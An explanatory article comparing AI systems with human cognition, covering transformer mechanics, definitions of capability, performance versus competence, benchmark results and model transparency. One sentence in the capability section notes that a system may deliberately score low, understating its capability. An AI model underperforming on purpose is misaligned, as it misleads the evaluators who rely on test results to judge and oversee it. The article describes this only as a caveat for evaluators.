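# Methods for comparing the capabilities of AI systems with human cognition

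## The systems compared and how each can be studied

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with human cognition to find out which does better on some range of tasks, and sometimes whether they do the tasks in a similar way. They give people and AI systems the same tests, or extrapolate from physical quantities, such as the size of a system or the amount of computation used to make it. They also take AI systems apart to find out what the internal parts do, a field known as interpretability, and record and disturb the activity of living brains. The AI systems are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. These programs and brains differ in material and origin, and even more in how much of their inner workings researchers can examine.

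### Trained neural networks

A language model is an artificial neural network: a very large arithmetical expression whose constants a computer has adjusted to fit examples. Its smallest unit, the artificial neuron, takes in a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f (a common choice turns negative sums into zero):

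output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The multipliers w are the network's weights, and a large model has billions of them. In a finished network, they stay the same from one use to the next. The neurons' outputs are called activations, and they change with every input. Engineers stack neurons in layers, so the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how it processes a piece of text. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Each token then gets a vector, a long list of numbers that can be thought of as encoding its possible meanings. The vectors pass through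 a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and ordinary layers of neurons.

Attention carries information from one place in the text to another. An attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head gives a share to that token and to each one before it, with the shares adding up to one. It then mixes information from those tokens into the token's vector in proportion to their shares. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector may start with features of both the animal and the sport, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier in the passage.

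After the last block, the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, with token i getting e^zᵢ divided by the sum of e^zⱼ over all tokens j. The program picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next. So-called reasoning models use the same loop but produce intermediate working before the answer.

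The weights start as random numbers. In the first phase of training, the training program takes a passage from a very large collection of text, has the network assign a probability to each possible next token, and computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the penalty, makes those changes, and moves on to more text. Later phases adjust the same weights further, using examples of instructions carried out well, human ratings of answers, and problems that require step-by-step working.

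Nobody writes down how a network should translate a sentence or solve an equation. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the penalty. The procedure the finished network follows is implicit in billions of weights, and people have to discover it afterwards, much as they would study a natural object. Keller and Eisenmann call it a puzzle that engineers know the hardware, the matrix multiplications and the training objective, yet models turn out to have capabilities that nobody predicted from these. This is part of what people mean when they call a network a black box. But anyone who has the weights can read any activation during any run, change it, and run the same input again to see what difference the change made.

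### Brains and human cognition

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses, mostly through chemicals. When the combined effect of these signals pushes its voltage past a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse to the synapses it forms with other cells. Learning changes the strength of synapses, among other things, and the designers of the first artificial networks took the idea of an adjustable weight from this. The resemblance is loose, because biological neurons come in many types, their signals unfold over time, and hormones and other chemicals alter how they respond.

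A human brain is usually estimated to have about 86 billion neurons and roughly a hundred trillion synapses or more. No instrument records more than a small fraction of their activity at once. Functional MRI covers the whole brain, but it measures changes in blood oxygen, and each measuring point, a few millimetres across, pools the activity of many thousands of cells over seconds. Scalp electrodes time events to the millisecond but locate them poorly. Fine electrodes inside the brain can record single neurons, but in people researchers can place them only where surgeons already have a medical reason to operate, and a recording typically captures some hundreds of cells at best, or a few in every billion. Researchers cannot measure the synaptic strengths of a living human brain, or return a person to the state she was in before a question and ask it again.

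Researchers disagree about what counts as cognition. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) lists definitions that range from computation over representations to an emergent property of complex systems. It finds that most researchers agree on a core of mechanisms, such as learning, memory and decision-making, that drive flexible and adaptive behaviour. Here, "human cognition" means that core together with perception, language and reasoning, so far as they affect what people can do, and leaves aside consciousness and feeling. People are the standard example of a cognitive system, so researchers have long measured other systems against them. The paper stresses that such comparisons can lead researchers to deny that an animal or machine has an ability because the test suited it badly, or to credit it with an ability it lacks.

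### Three levels of explanation

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that fully understanding any information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels, and he used a cash register to show how the levels differ.

At the first level, one describes what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds prices because addition, unlike multiplication, satisfies the rules of shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order in which goods reach the till should not change the bill. Paying for the goods in two separate piles should come to the same total, and a customer who returns everything should have spent nothing.

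The second level concerns the procedure and how the machine represents what it works on. A register may hold prices as decimal numerals and add the rightmost digits first, carrying a one when the sum passes nine. If it used Roman numerals, it would need a different procedure. The third level is the material. Old registers added with toothed metal wheels, newer ones use transistors, and a child adding on paper may be following the same procedure with neurons.

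Two systems can therefore agree at one level and differ at another. A child who counts on her fingers gets the same small totals as a cash register by a different procedure, and she will make mistakes on different sums. This is why the second level matters so much for prediction. Someone who knows that a cash register holds only six digits can predict that it will fail on a seven-digit bill without testing it.

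Engineers know the third level of a language model completely. They also know what they trained it to do, although it is debatable whether "predict the next token" describes what a model is doing when it proves a theorem. The second level is mostly unknown, but occasionally researchers learn enough about it to explain a failure. For example, Voudouris and his colleagues describe how language models struggled with sums such as 100100100 + 999999. Much of the trouble came from the tokens, because a common number like "100" reaches the network as a single unit, without separate digits to line up. The failures had looked like a lack of number sense, but the models' results improved greatly when researchers reduced the token problem. Knowledge of the brain is patchy at all three levels, and psychologists have mostly inferred what they know of the second from behaviour.

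In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing proposed comparing machines with people by their behaviour. He considered the question of whether machines can think too ill-defined to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing or hearing either, and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years machines would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He acknowledged that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and argued that this does not matter if the machine plays the game well. Most comparisons since then have also relied on behaviour. A modern benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring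 the results, also measures performance without examining internal processes, but it does not use an interrogator.

### An uneven comparison in 2026

By that standard, AI systems had surpassed most people on some very hard tasks by the autumn of 2026, but fell well short of them on others where one might have expected similar success.

The first case, from mathematics, is *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a set of 43 problems. It is the hardest part of a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. A typical problem in the wider benchmark takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The AI system may reason at length and run code, and it submits a short program that returns the answer, which a computer can check. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the best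 score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, gave the model's score as 97.6%, which is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

The figure comes from OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The two scores also come from slightly different problem sets, because Epoch AI corrected twelve of the Tier 4 problems and dropped seven in June 2026. But a rise from 5% of the problems to nearly all of them in fourteen months is far too large for these changes to explain. Checking only the answer, however, gives a lucky shortcut the same mark as a proof. GPT-6 Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model. According to 量子位, the mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said that AI systems used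 to find numerical workarounds and that this solution was quite close to his own.

The same model did far worse on a related task. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked five AI systems to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that mathematicians had not yet settled. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures (3%) and the other four systems resolved none. The result shows that a near-perfect score on problems with known answers is a poor guide to performance on open ones. It does not show that the systems are worse than mathematicians, who had not resolved these conjectures either.

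The second case is from research on AI itself, and here people had done the task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave each question to an AI agent, a language model set up to work through a long task on a computer. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the open web. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

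The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The main problem was the agents' judgment. They began with sensible hypotheses, close to the ones the authors had started with, but gave them up after small, weak tests. One agent planned about forty hours of exploration and stopped after five. When automated reviewers objected to a study's design, the agents added caveats to the text but did not change the design.

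Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew they were reading a machine's work, and they had spent months on questions that the agents had days to answer. However, lack of time does not seem to be the main problem, since both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all of the same failures. Neither model is GPT-6 Astra, so the mathematics results and the research results come from different systems. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar unevenness among the company's own agents, which succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users.

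Before showing them any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators, all of whom work on AI research, evaluation or policy, to predict how the agents would perform. The median respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper that a reviewer would at least weakly accept. Ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not, and nine of the eleven who answered expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The respondents therefore foresaw the agents' poor judgment but badly underestimated their engineering. They were relying on general experience with such models. They might have predicted better from a closer study of test results, the model's size and training, or its internal parts, or from a better account of how human researchers decide that an idea has failed.

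## What it means for one system to be more capable than another

The reviewers rejected the AI agents' two papers, but the agents might have done better with different instructions, or worse on different questions. A claim about the agents' capabilities also covers those untested cases, so a single good or bad result cannot settle it. Comparing two systems therefore requires a definition of capability that specifies which results count.

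The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". They adapted this from an old account of human abilities, on which a woman who would swim if she chose to is able to swim. The account needs some work before it fits a language model, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to try to do something.

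### Reliability, conditions and trying

To show why reliability matters, Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random, with all tokens equally likely. This program might print the right answer to any question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would print a particular three-token answer about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, but that one success wouldn't show that it can do arithmetic. A capable model has to succeed across a range of questions, and how often it has to succeed depends on what the assessment is for. A translation program that is right nine times in ten may be useful, but a chatbot that produces hate speech once in a thousand replies may be a problem for its owner.

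The background conditions are everything in a test apart from the system and the question. If the question is whether someone can tell Ming vases from forgeries, they include the light in the room and how long the person may look. For a language model, they include the wording around the question, the way the software splits text into tokens, and the rule for choosing the next token. Harding and Sharadin treat the model as its architecture and weights. On this view, a filter that blocks every harmful answer removes the product's ability to give such answers, but the model inside the product still has that ability.

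Trying matters because a model can give a right answer by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to reply "57" to whatever he asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model prints 57, which is correct, but it has not added anything. Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at X if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at X, which does not assume that models have intentions. Under their test, the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to X, and stay the same when he changes something that does not. If he replaces 34 with 35, a model that is adding will print 58, while a model that is following the instruction will still print 57. If he replaces the plus sign with the word "plus", the answer should stay the same. A model whose answers are always one too low also passes the test for trying to add, even though it gets every sum wrong.

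BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Much of its success came from simple rules that happened to give the right answers on those tests, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer, its scores fell.

On the full definition, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which its attempts at X reliably succeed. To apply it, a tester puts many questions to the model under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and looks for a set of conditions in which the rest are reliably correct. Discarding too many outputs is risky. If a model attempts only 12 of 1,000 questions and gets all 12 right, that is very little evidence about how it would do on the other 988. A system may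 also score low on purpose, in which case its score understates its capability.

### A model that needs one particular prompt

Suppose that a model translates Latin well if the prompt opens with "You are a professor of classics", and otherwise replies with remarks about ancient Rome. By Harding and Sharadin's definition it can translate Latin, because succeeding under one set of conditions is enough. That seems right if the question is what a determined user could get out of the model, but it is a poor guide to what most users will get. Harding and Sharadin therefore allow for a narrower ability, relative to the setting in which people will use the model. If a company builds the model into an app with a fixed prompt that lacks the opening about a professor, then in this narrower sense the model cannot translate Latin in the app.

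Deciding how much help a prompt may give is harder. If the prompt contains the finished translation, the test for trying detects this, because the model will give the same English sentence for a different Latin one. But a model whose prompt contains a Latin grammar and a dictionary passes the test. It then shows that it can translate with those references, which many people could also do, slowly. A claim about capability should therefore state its conditions. In what follows, a system's capability is what it would reliably succeed at, under stated conditions, if it tried.

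A model that never tries is a problem for the definition. If developers trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to produce hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, just as someone terrified of spiders could easily pick one up if she could bring herself to try. Harding and Sharadin suggest a fix that other philosophers devised for humans, which is to require that the system have an available action that would normally result in X. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce the text that carries it out, so under this requirement the perfectly trained model lacks the ability to produce hate speech.

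Harding and Sharadin also admit that their test for trying has limits. It cannot distinguish between two procedures that give the same outputs in all conditions. In translation, almost any change to the input matters to the task, so the tester can vary little without affecting it. In such cases, the tester may have to look inside the model.

### Performance and competence

The definition assumes that a capability can stay the same while results vary. Cognitive scientists describe this using two terms from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Performance is what a system does on a particular occasion, and competence is the underlying capacity, which performance may reveal or hide. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip, whereas an English speaker who cannot follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the necessary knowledge.

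Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence in machines as carefully as psychologists do in infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys, and one might infer that they do not know that objects fall. But babies also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore staged puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. Infants stared longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. Looking time is an indirect measure, but it does not depend on skilful hands, and it led psychologists to conclude that infants do know that objects fall.

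In another of Firestone's cases, the difference between humans and chimpanzees remained even when the test did not require speech. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore had a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, raised in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but never the rules for building sentences. This made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

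Firestone draws three rules for fair comparison from experiments on image classifiers, networks that label pictures. His first rule is to give machines the same limits as humans. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, could make a classifier misidentify an object, and many researchers took this as proof that machines see quite differently from us. Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and searched for changes that would still fool them. The changes that made the networks label a cat as a dog also made it look doglike to people, at least when they saw it briefly.

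Firestone also recommends placing the same limits on humans as on machines. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it may call a meaningless pattern of bars a "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Beating chance is a weak standard, but the result suggests that the fixed list explains some of the classifier's strange answers.

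His remaining rule is to fit the task to each system, even if this means using different materials. In one study, people could recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph but failed abruptly when the patch shrank slightly, whereas networks' accuracy declined gradually. The experimenters had chosen the patches by testing people. When another team chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy dropped as sharply as people's had.

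Firestone's rules are for finding out whether people and machines process information alike, so they need some care when the question is which performs better. Blurring a machine's input helps explain why it makes odd mistakes, but a hospital choosing between a radiologist and a program will give the program the sharpest scan available. Harding and Sharadin, who discuss comparisons between models, recommend testing each model under the conditions in which it does best, as long as its outputs still count as attempts. Some large benchmarks instead give every model the same prompt, which puts the model that the prompt suits least at a disadvantage, even though it looks fairer.

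### Two opposite errors

A system can pass a test without having the capacity the test is meant to measure. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz give the example of Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. He was responding to cues his owner gave unknowingly. A language model can similarly give correct answers by recalling its training data. Harding and Sharadin report that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so a high score on that set would be little evidence of how well it handles new ones.

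One can also wrongly deny a capacity because a system fails, or because it succeeds in an unfamiliar way. Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that comparative psychologists have learned to guard against giving both too much credit and too little, while critics of AI have mostly guarded against giving too much. He calls the habit of measuring other creatures and machines against an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation". A common complaint is that neural networks need far too much practice. The Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that human learning draws on many more examples than common sense supposes. Even if the complaint is right, it concerns how AlphaGo acquired its skill and is irrelevant to predicting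 which of the two will win the next game.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two forms of this bias. One is auxiliary oversight, in which a researcher takes a failure as proof of incompetence when something incidental to the capacity caused it. Hu and Frank tested whether language models are sensitive to English grammar by asking them which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, without asking a question. This comparison often showed more grammatical knowledge, because a model can favour grammatical sentences without being good at answering questions about grammar.

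Too little computation can hide a competence as well. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental language model that can run its internal processing for more or fewer rounds before it answers. In one test, they gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the "____ were too big". With the same weights and the same question, the model favoured "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks" after more.

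Millière and Rathkopf call the other form mechanistic chauvinism. This is the mistake of concluding that a model lacks real competence because it uses a different procedure from people, even when it matches or beats them. They argue that competence depends on how general the procedure is. A model with a general method for addition would be competent even if nobody adds that way, whereas one that looked up sums in a memorised table would not, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. Generality is also a better basis for prediction than resemblance to humans, since a general method will work on sums that nobody has tested. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a place to start looking, but not as conditions that every competent system must meet, even if people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language.

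### A comparison that changed with the instructions

A study of nested sentences shows how easily an unequal test can produce the wrong ranking. In "The dogs that the neighbour whom the children like owns bark," the verb "owns" has to agree with "neighbour", although the plural "children" is nearer, and "bark" has to agree with "dogs", nine words earlier. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult agreements of this kind better than language models.

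Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people and the models had taken the test under different conditions. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences, with no indication of the task. Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt as a substitute for the people's preparation. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had faced.

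A few examples in a prompt only approximately match a training session with feedback. But the examples could hardly have taught the model English grammar from scratch. They probably showed it what the task was, and it already had the grammatical competence. Anyone who relied on the original comparison would have wrongly predicted that the model would fail on the more deeply nested sentences.

Lampinen's 2023 study tested models that are now old, so it is not evidence of how today's systems compare with people. The flaw it exposed is still a concern, however, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as a warning about comparisons in which people receive instructions and practice trials while models receive neither.

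### Relative capability

One system is more capable than another if it does better on a stated range of tasks, under stated conditions and with stated resources. The conditions include instructions, practice and tools. The resources include time, money and computation, and changing them can change which system does better. For example, one system may be ahead after an hour and the other after a week.

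A comparison must also specify what each system includes. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a language model may gain a capacity it lacks on its own when engineers add software around it. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably once they had explicit steps for reasoning and checking. People also do much of their thinking with notebooks and calculators. Comparing a person with a calculator to a model without one is legitimate if that is the choice someone faces, but the result should not be presented as a comparison between the model and an unaided person.

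The definition can be made more exact. Let p_A(t) be the rate at which system A succeeds at task t when it is set on doing it, under the stated conditions and with the stated resources. A is more capable than B on a range of tasks if

p_A(t) ≥ p_B(t) for every task t in the range, and p_A(t) > p_B(t) for at least one.

Often neither system meets this standard. The following success rates are invented:

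| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a business letter | 95% | 70% |
| Find the error in a short program | 90% | 60% |
| Summarise a recorded phone call | 0% | 40% |

A is more capable on the first two tasks taken together, and B is more capable on the third. Across all three, neither is more capable than the other. Mathematicians call such an ordering partial because it leaves some pairs unranked.

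Averaging the task scores always produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on how much each task matters. With equal weight on each task, A scores about 62% and B about 57%. If phone calls make up half the work and the other tasks a quarter each, A scores about 46% and B 52.5%. The test results cannot determine the right weights, so an office that mostly handles letters and one that mostly handles calls can rightly choose different systems from the same table.

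A system is not more capable overall just because it can do something that another cannot. A pocket calculator instantly finds the square root of a ten-digit number, which hardly anyone can do in their head, yet nobody thinks it is more capable than a person. Similarly, if people can do a task that an AI system cannot, the system is not at least as good as people at everything, but it could still be better at most things, or at the things somebody needs.

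A zero in such a table may also depend on the test conditions. Suppose A scores zero on summarising recorded calls because it accepts only text. If a transcription program first turned the recordings into text, A might summarise 80% of the calls correctly, and would then be ahead on every task. Whether this comparison is fair depends on whether A's users would have the program.

The more tasks a claim of superiority covers, the harder it is to support, because it fails if the other system does better on even one of them. If two systems were equally likely to lead on each task, and the results were independent across tasks, the probability that one of them led on all n tasks would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is one in four for three tasks and about one in 500 for ten. In practice, a system that is good at one task is often good at similar ones, so one system leads on every task more often than this.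 Such a lead is most likely when the tasks are similar, and least likely when people and AI systems are compared on many kinds of work.

### Whether every failure can be excused

A sceptic may object that competence is untestable. If a model's defenders can blame each failure on the prompt, the tokens or the time limit, no result can be evidence against their claim.

However, an excuse of this kind can be tested, because it implies that the system will succeed once the obstacle is gone. Voudouris and colleagues describe how dogs did badly in experiments where a reward moved out of sight inside a container, which suggested that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. Other researchers suspected that the container was distracting the dogs, so they devised different tasks, and the results now suggest that dogs do have the ability. If the dogs had kept failing, the excuse would no longer have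 been convincing.

Kim and colleagues trained nine image classifiers to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone considers whether the comparison was unfair to the networks. Giving them blurrier vision, closer to that of humans, would not help them, and they had the same two labels to choose from as people did. The task also does not seem tailored to humans, since ducklings and pigeons can do similar ones. He concludes that these networks differed from people in more than performance, though he allows that another test might show otherwise. His conclusion applies to networks of that design from the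 2010s, not to AI systems in general.

The objection has more force when people disagree about what the competence includes. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or surpass the average person on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible, and add that people also have to keep track of steps but can look back at the shuffled alphabet. They would treat a demand as incidental if it is conceptually separate from the capacity in question and comes from parts of the system that do not explain its successes. Whether counting along an alphabet is separate from seeing the analogy depends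 partly on how we define analogical reasoning, which experiments cannot settle.

Someone choosing between a person and a model for such puzzles does not need to know why the model fails. If the model cannot run code in that work, its failures count against it whatever their cause. If it can, the comparison should use its results with code.

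## Transparent systems and black boxes

People call an AI system transparent if they can look inside it to see why it failed at a puzzle or whether it will fail at the next one, and a black box if they cannot. Both terms conflate several kinds of knowledge. A researcher can have every number in a network without knowing what procedure the network carries out, and a programmer can know a procedure exactly without being able to predict what it will do next.

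### Access, understanding and prediction

Access is the ability to read and change a system's internal parts, which anyone who has downloaded a model's weights has. Algorithmic understanding means having a description of the system's procedure that people can follow to derive its answers, as a person who knows the rule for carrying a one can derive the totals on a cash register. Prediction here means saying what a system will do in a new case without running it on that case. Running it first doesn't count because anyone with a copy of the program can do that without understanding it.

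People easily mistake access to a system for an understanding of how it works. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise this habit in their article *Seeing without knowing*. The neuroscientist Jessica Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, calls neural networks completely transparent in one sense, since researchers can read every parameter and activation. On her account, whether something is a black box depends on what one wants to know about it.

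Whether a system is a black box also depends on who is examining it. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" may refer to a property of an AI system or to what somebody knows about it. A model that a company runs on its own computers is a black box to its customers in the strict sense, because they see only inputs and outputs. To the company, it is a black box only in the looser sense that nobody understands its procedure. In what follows, a transparent system is one whose internals people can access and whose procedure they understand.

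### How Lipton and Creel divide transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. This depends more on the model's size than on its type, so a small neural network may be simulatable when a decision tree with thousands of branches is not. A language model with a billion weights needs roughly a billion multiplications for each token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need over thirty years to produce a single token.

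Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. He warns that such explanations can mislead even in simple models. For example, in a formula for flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age and weak immunity. If it leaves them out, the weight may partly reflect frailty, since frail people are more likely to get the vaccine.

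Lipton uses his remaining term, algorithmic transparency, to mean knowledge of the training method, such as a proof that training will always arrive at the same solution. The term is easy to confuse with algorithmic understanding. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses all three of Lipton's terms, but applies algorithmic transparency to models whose calculation from input to output can be inspected, which is closer to access.

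The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Climate models often lack it because programmers have added so many local fixes, with no basis in theory, that the simple description of the algorithm no longer matches the program. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists once ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors previously unknown in their field. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular run of the program, including the hardware and data. When cosmic rays flip bits in the detectors of a balloon-borne telescope, nobody can find the error by reading the program.

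Creel's functional transparency is close to algorithmic understanding, and Lipton's decomposability is the same understanding achieved part by part. Structural and run transparency both require access, but access does not guarantee either. A system is simulatable if a person can predict its answers by hand. Creel objects that working through one case is too weak a test, since someone might trace only the path that leads straight to an error message. Predicting how a program will treat untried inputs requires knowing how its parts work together.

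### Five systems compared

The placings below are approximate, and the last column concerns prediction without running the system on the case.

| System | Access | Algorithmic understanding | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Full | Full | Exact |
| Deep Blue | Full for its makers | Full for its makers | Poor for single moves, good for the quality of play |
| Open-weight language model | Full for anyone | Fragments | Fair on tasks like those tested, uncertain beyond them |
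| Language model behind its maker's interface | None for users, full for the maker | Fragments, mostly on the maker's side | Much the same, until the maker changes the model |
| Human brain | Very little | Little | Good in familiar situations |

A calculator works too fast for anyone to follow, but a person can check its work afterwards, as Creel says of simple computations in general. Someone who knows the calculator's procedure can also predict where it will go wrong. For example, a cheap calculator that keeps eight digits and drops the rest gives 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3.

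Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and chose the move that left it best off against its opponent's best replies. Its programmers understood this procedure. But it could examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person checking one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to work out the same move.

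In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) explain why Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting particular moves. The programmers were not world champions themselves, so a program that played only the moves they thought good could not have beaten Kasparov. They could justifiably expect its moves to tend to lead towards winning positions. This prediction about results was modest, since an earlier version had lost to Kasparov the year before.

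An open-weight language model is one whose maker has published the weights, so anyone with enough computing power has access to it. Access to the weights does not by itself explain the procedure the network follows. Creel observes that someone with the weights could trace every artificial neuron's response to an image and work out the network's answer, yet still not know why the network gets it right. In their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as trying to translate a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. They acknowledge that most work so far covers only parts of that goal.

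People who use a model only through an interface cannot examine its weights to predict what it will do. They send text and receive text, and the developer may have added instructions or filters that they never see. The developer may also replace the model, which can make predictions based on the old one unreliable. Otherwise, their predictions are not much worse than predictions about open-weight models, because in both cases people mostly extrapolate from earlier results.

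Brains are the least accessible of these systems. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can measure and replicate a language model's whole training history, but not a brain's. Lipton remarks that humans have none of his three forms of transparency. Yet people routinely predict one another's behaviour. A man who tells a colleague that a meeting has moved to ten o'clock can be fairly sure that she will turn up at ten, and that she will take the stairs if the lift is broken, because he knows what she wants and roughly what she can do. Deep Blue's developers predicted its play in much the same way, from its goal and its strength, although they also knew its mechanism.

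Knowing a system's procedure is therefore not always necessary for predicting its behavior, and it is not enough to predict everything the system does. But predictions made without it can fail when circumstances change. *Trading places*, an article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels and can also cause headaches. A program might learn to use the headaches to predict whether a patient's Parkinson's symptoms will improve. If patients then took a painkiller, their headaches would go away but L-DOPA would still relieve their symptoms, so the program's predictions would be wrong. Someone who knew that dopamine was responsible for the improvement would not make this mistake.

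### What the builders of a language model know

People often respond to the claim that language models are black boxes by saying that we know how they work because we built them. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel defend a version of this view in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), arguing that people designed the structure of these networks and know what they are for and which mathematical function they are trained to approximate. They add that every computational system, from pendulums to databases, will behave in ways we cannot predict or control, and they regard claims of mystery as a way of selling AI. The computer scientist Matt Welsh took the opposite view in *Communications of the ACM* in 2023, writing that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work".

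Both claims are defensible because they concern different things. Guest and colleagues list items from Marr's first and third levels, but none from the second, the procedure. Creel makes a related distinction between two algorithms in any machine learning system, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. The builders of a language model wrote the first, but a tester needs the second to tell which sentences the model will mistranslate.

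The remark about pendulums and databases is true, but it concerns prediction. Deep Blue illustrates it well, since its programmers could not foresee its moves even though they could state the rule it used to choose them. Nobody can yet state the rule a large language model uses to choose its words in a translation, so its unpredictability is of a different kind.

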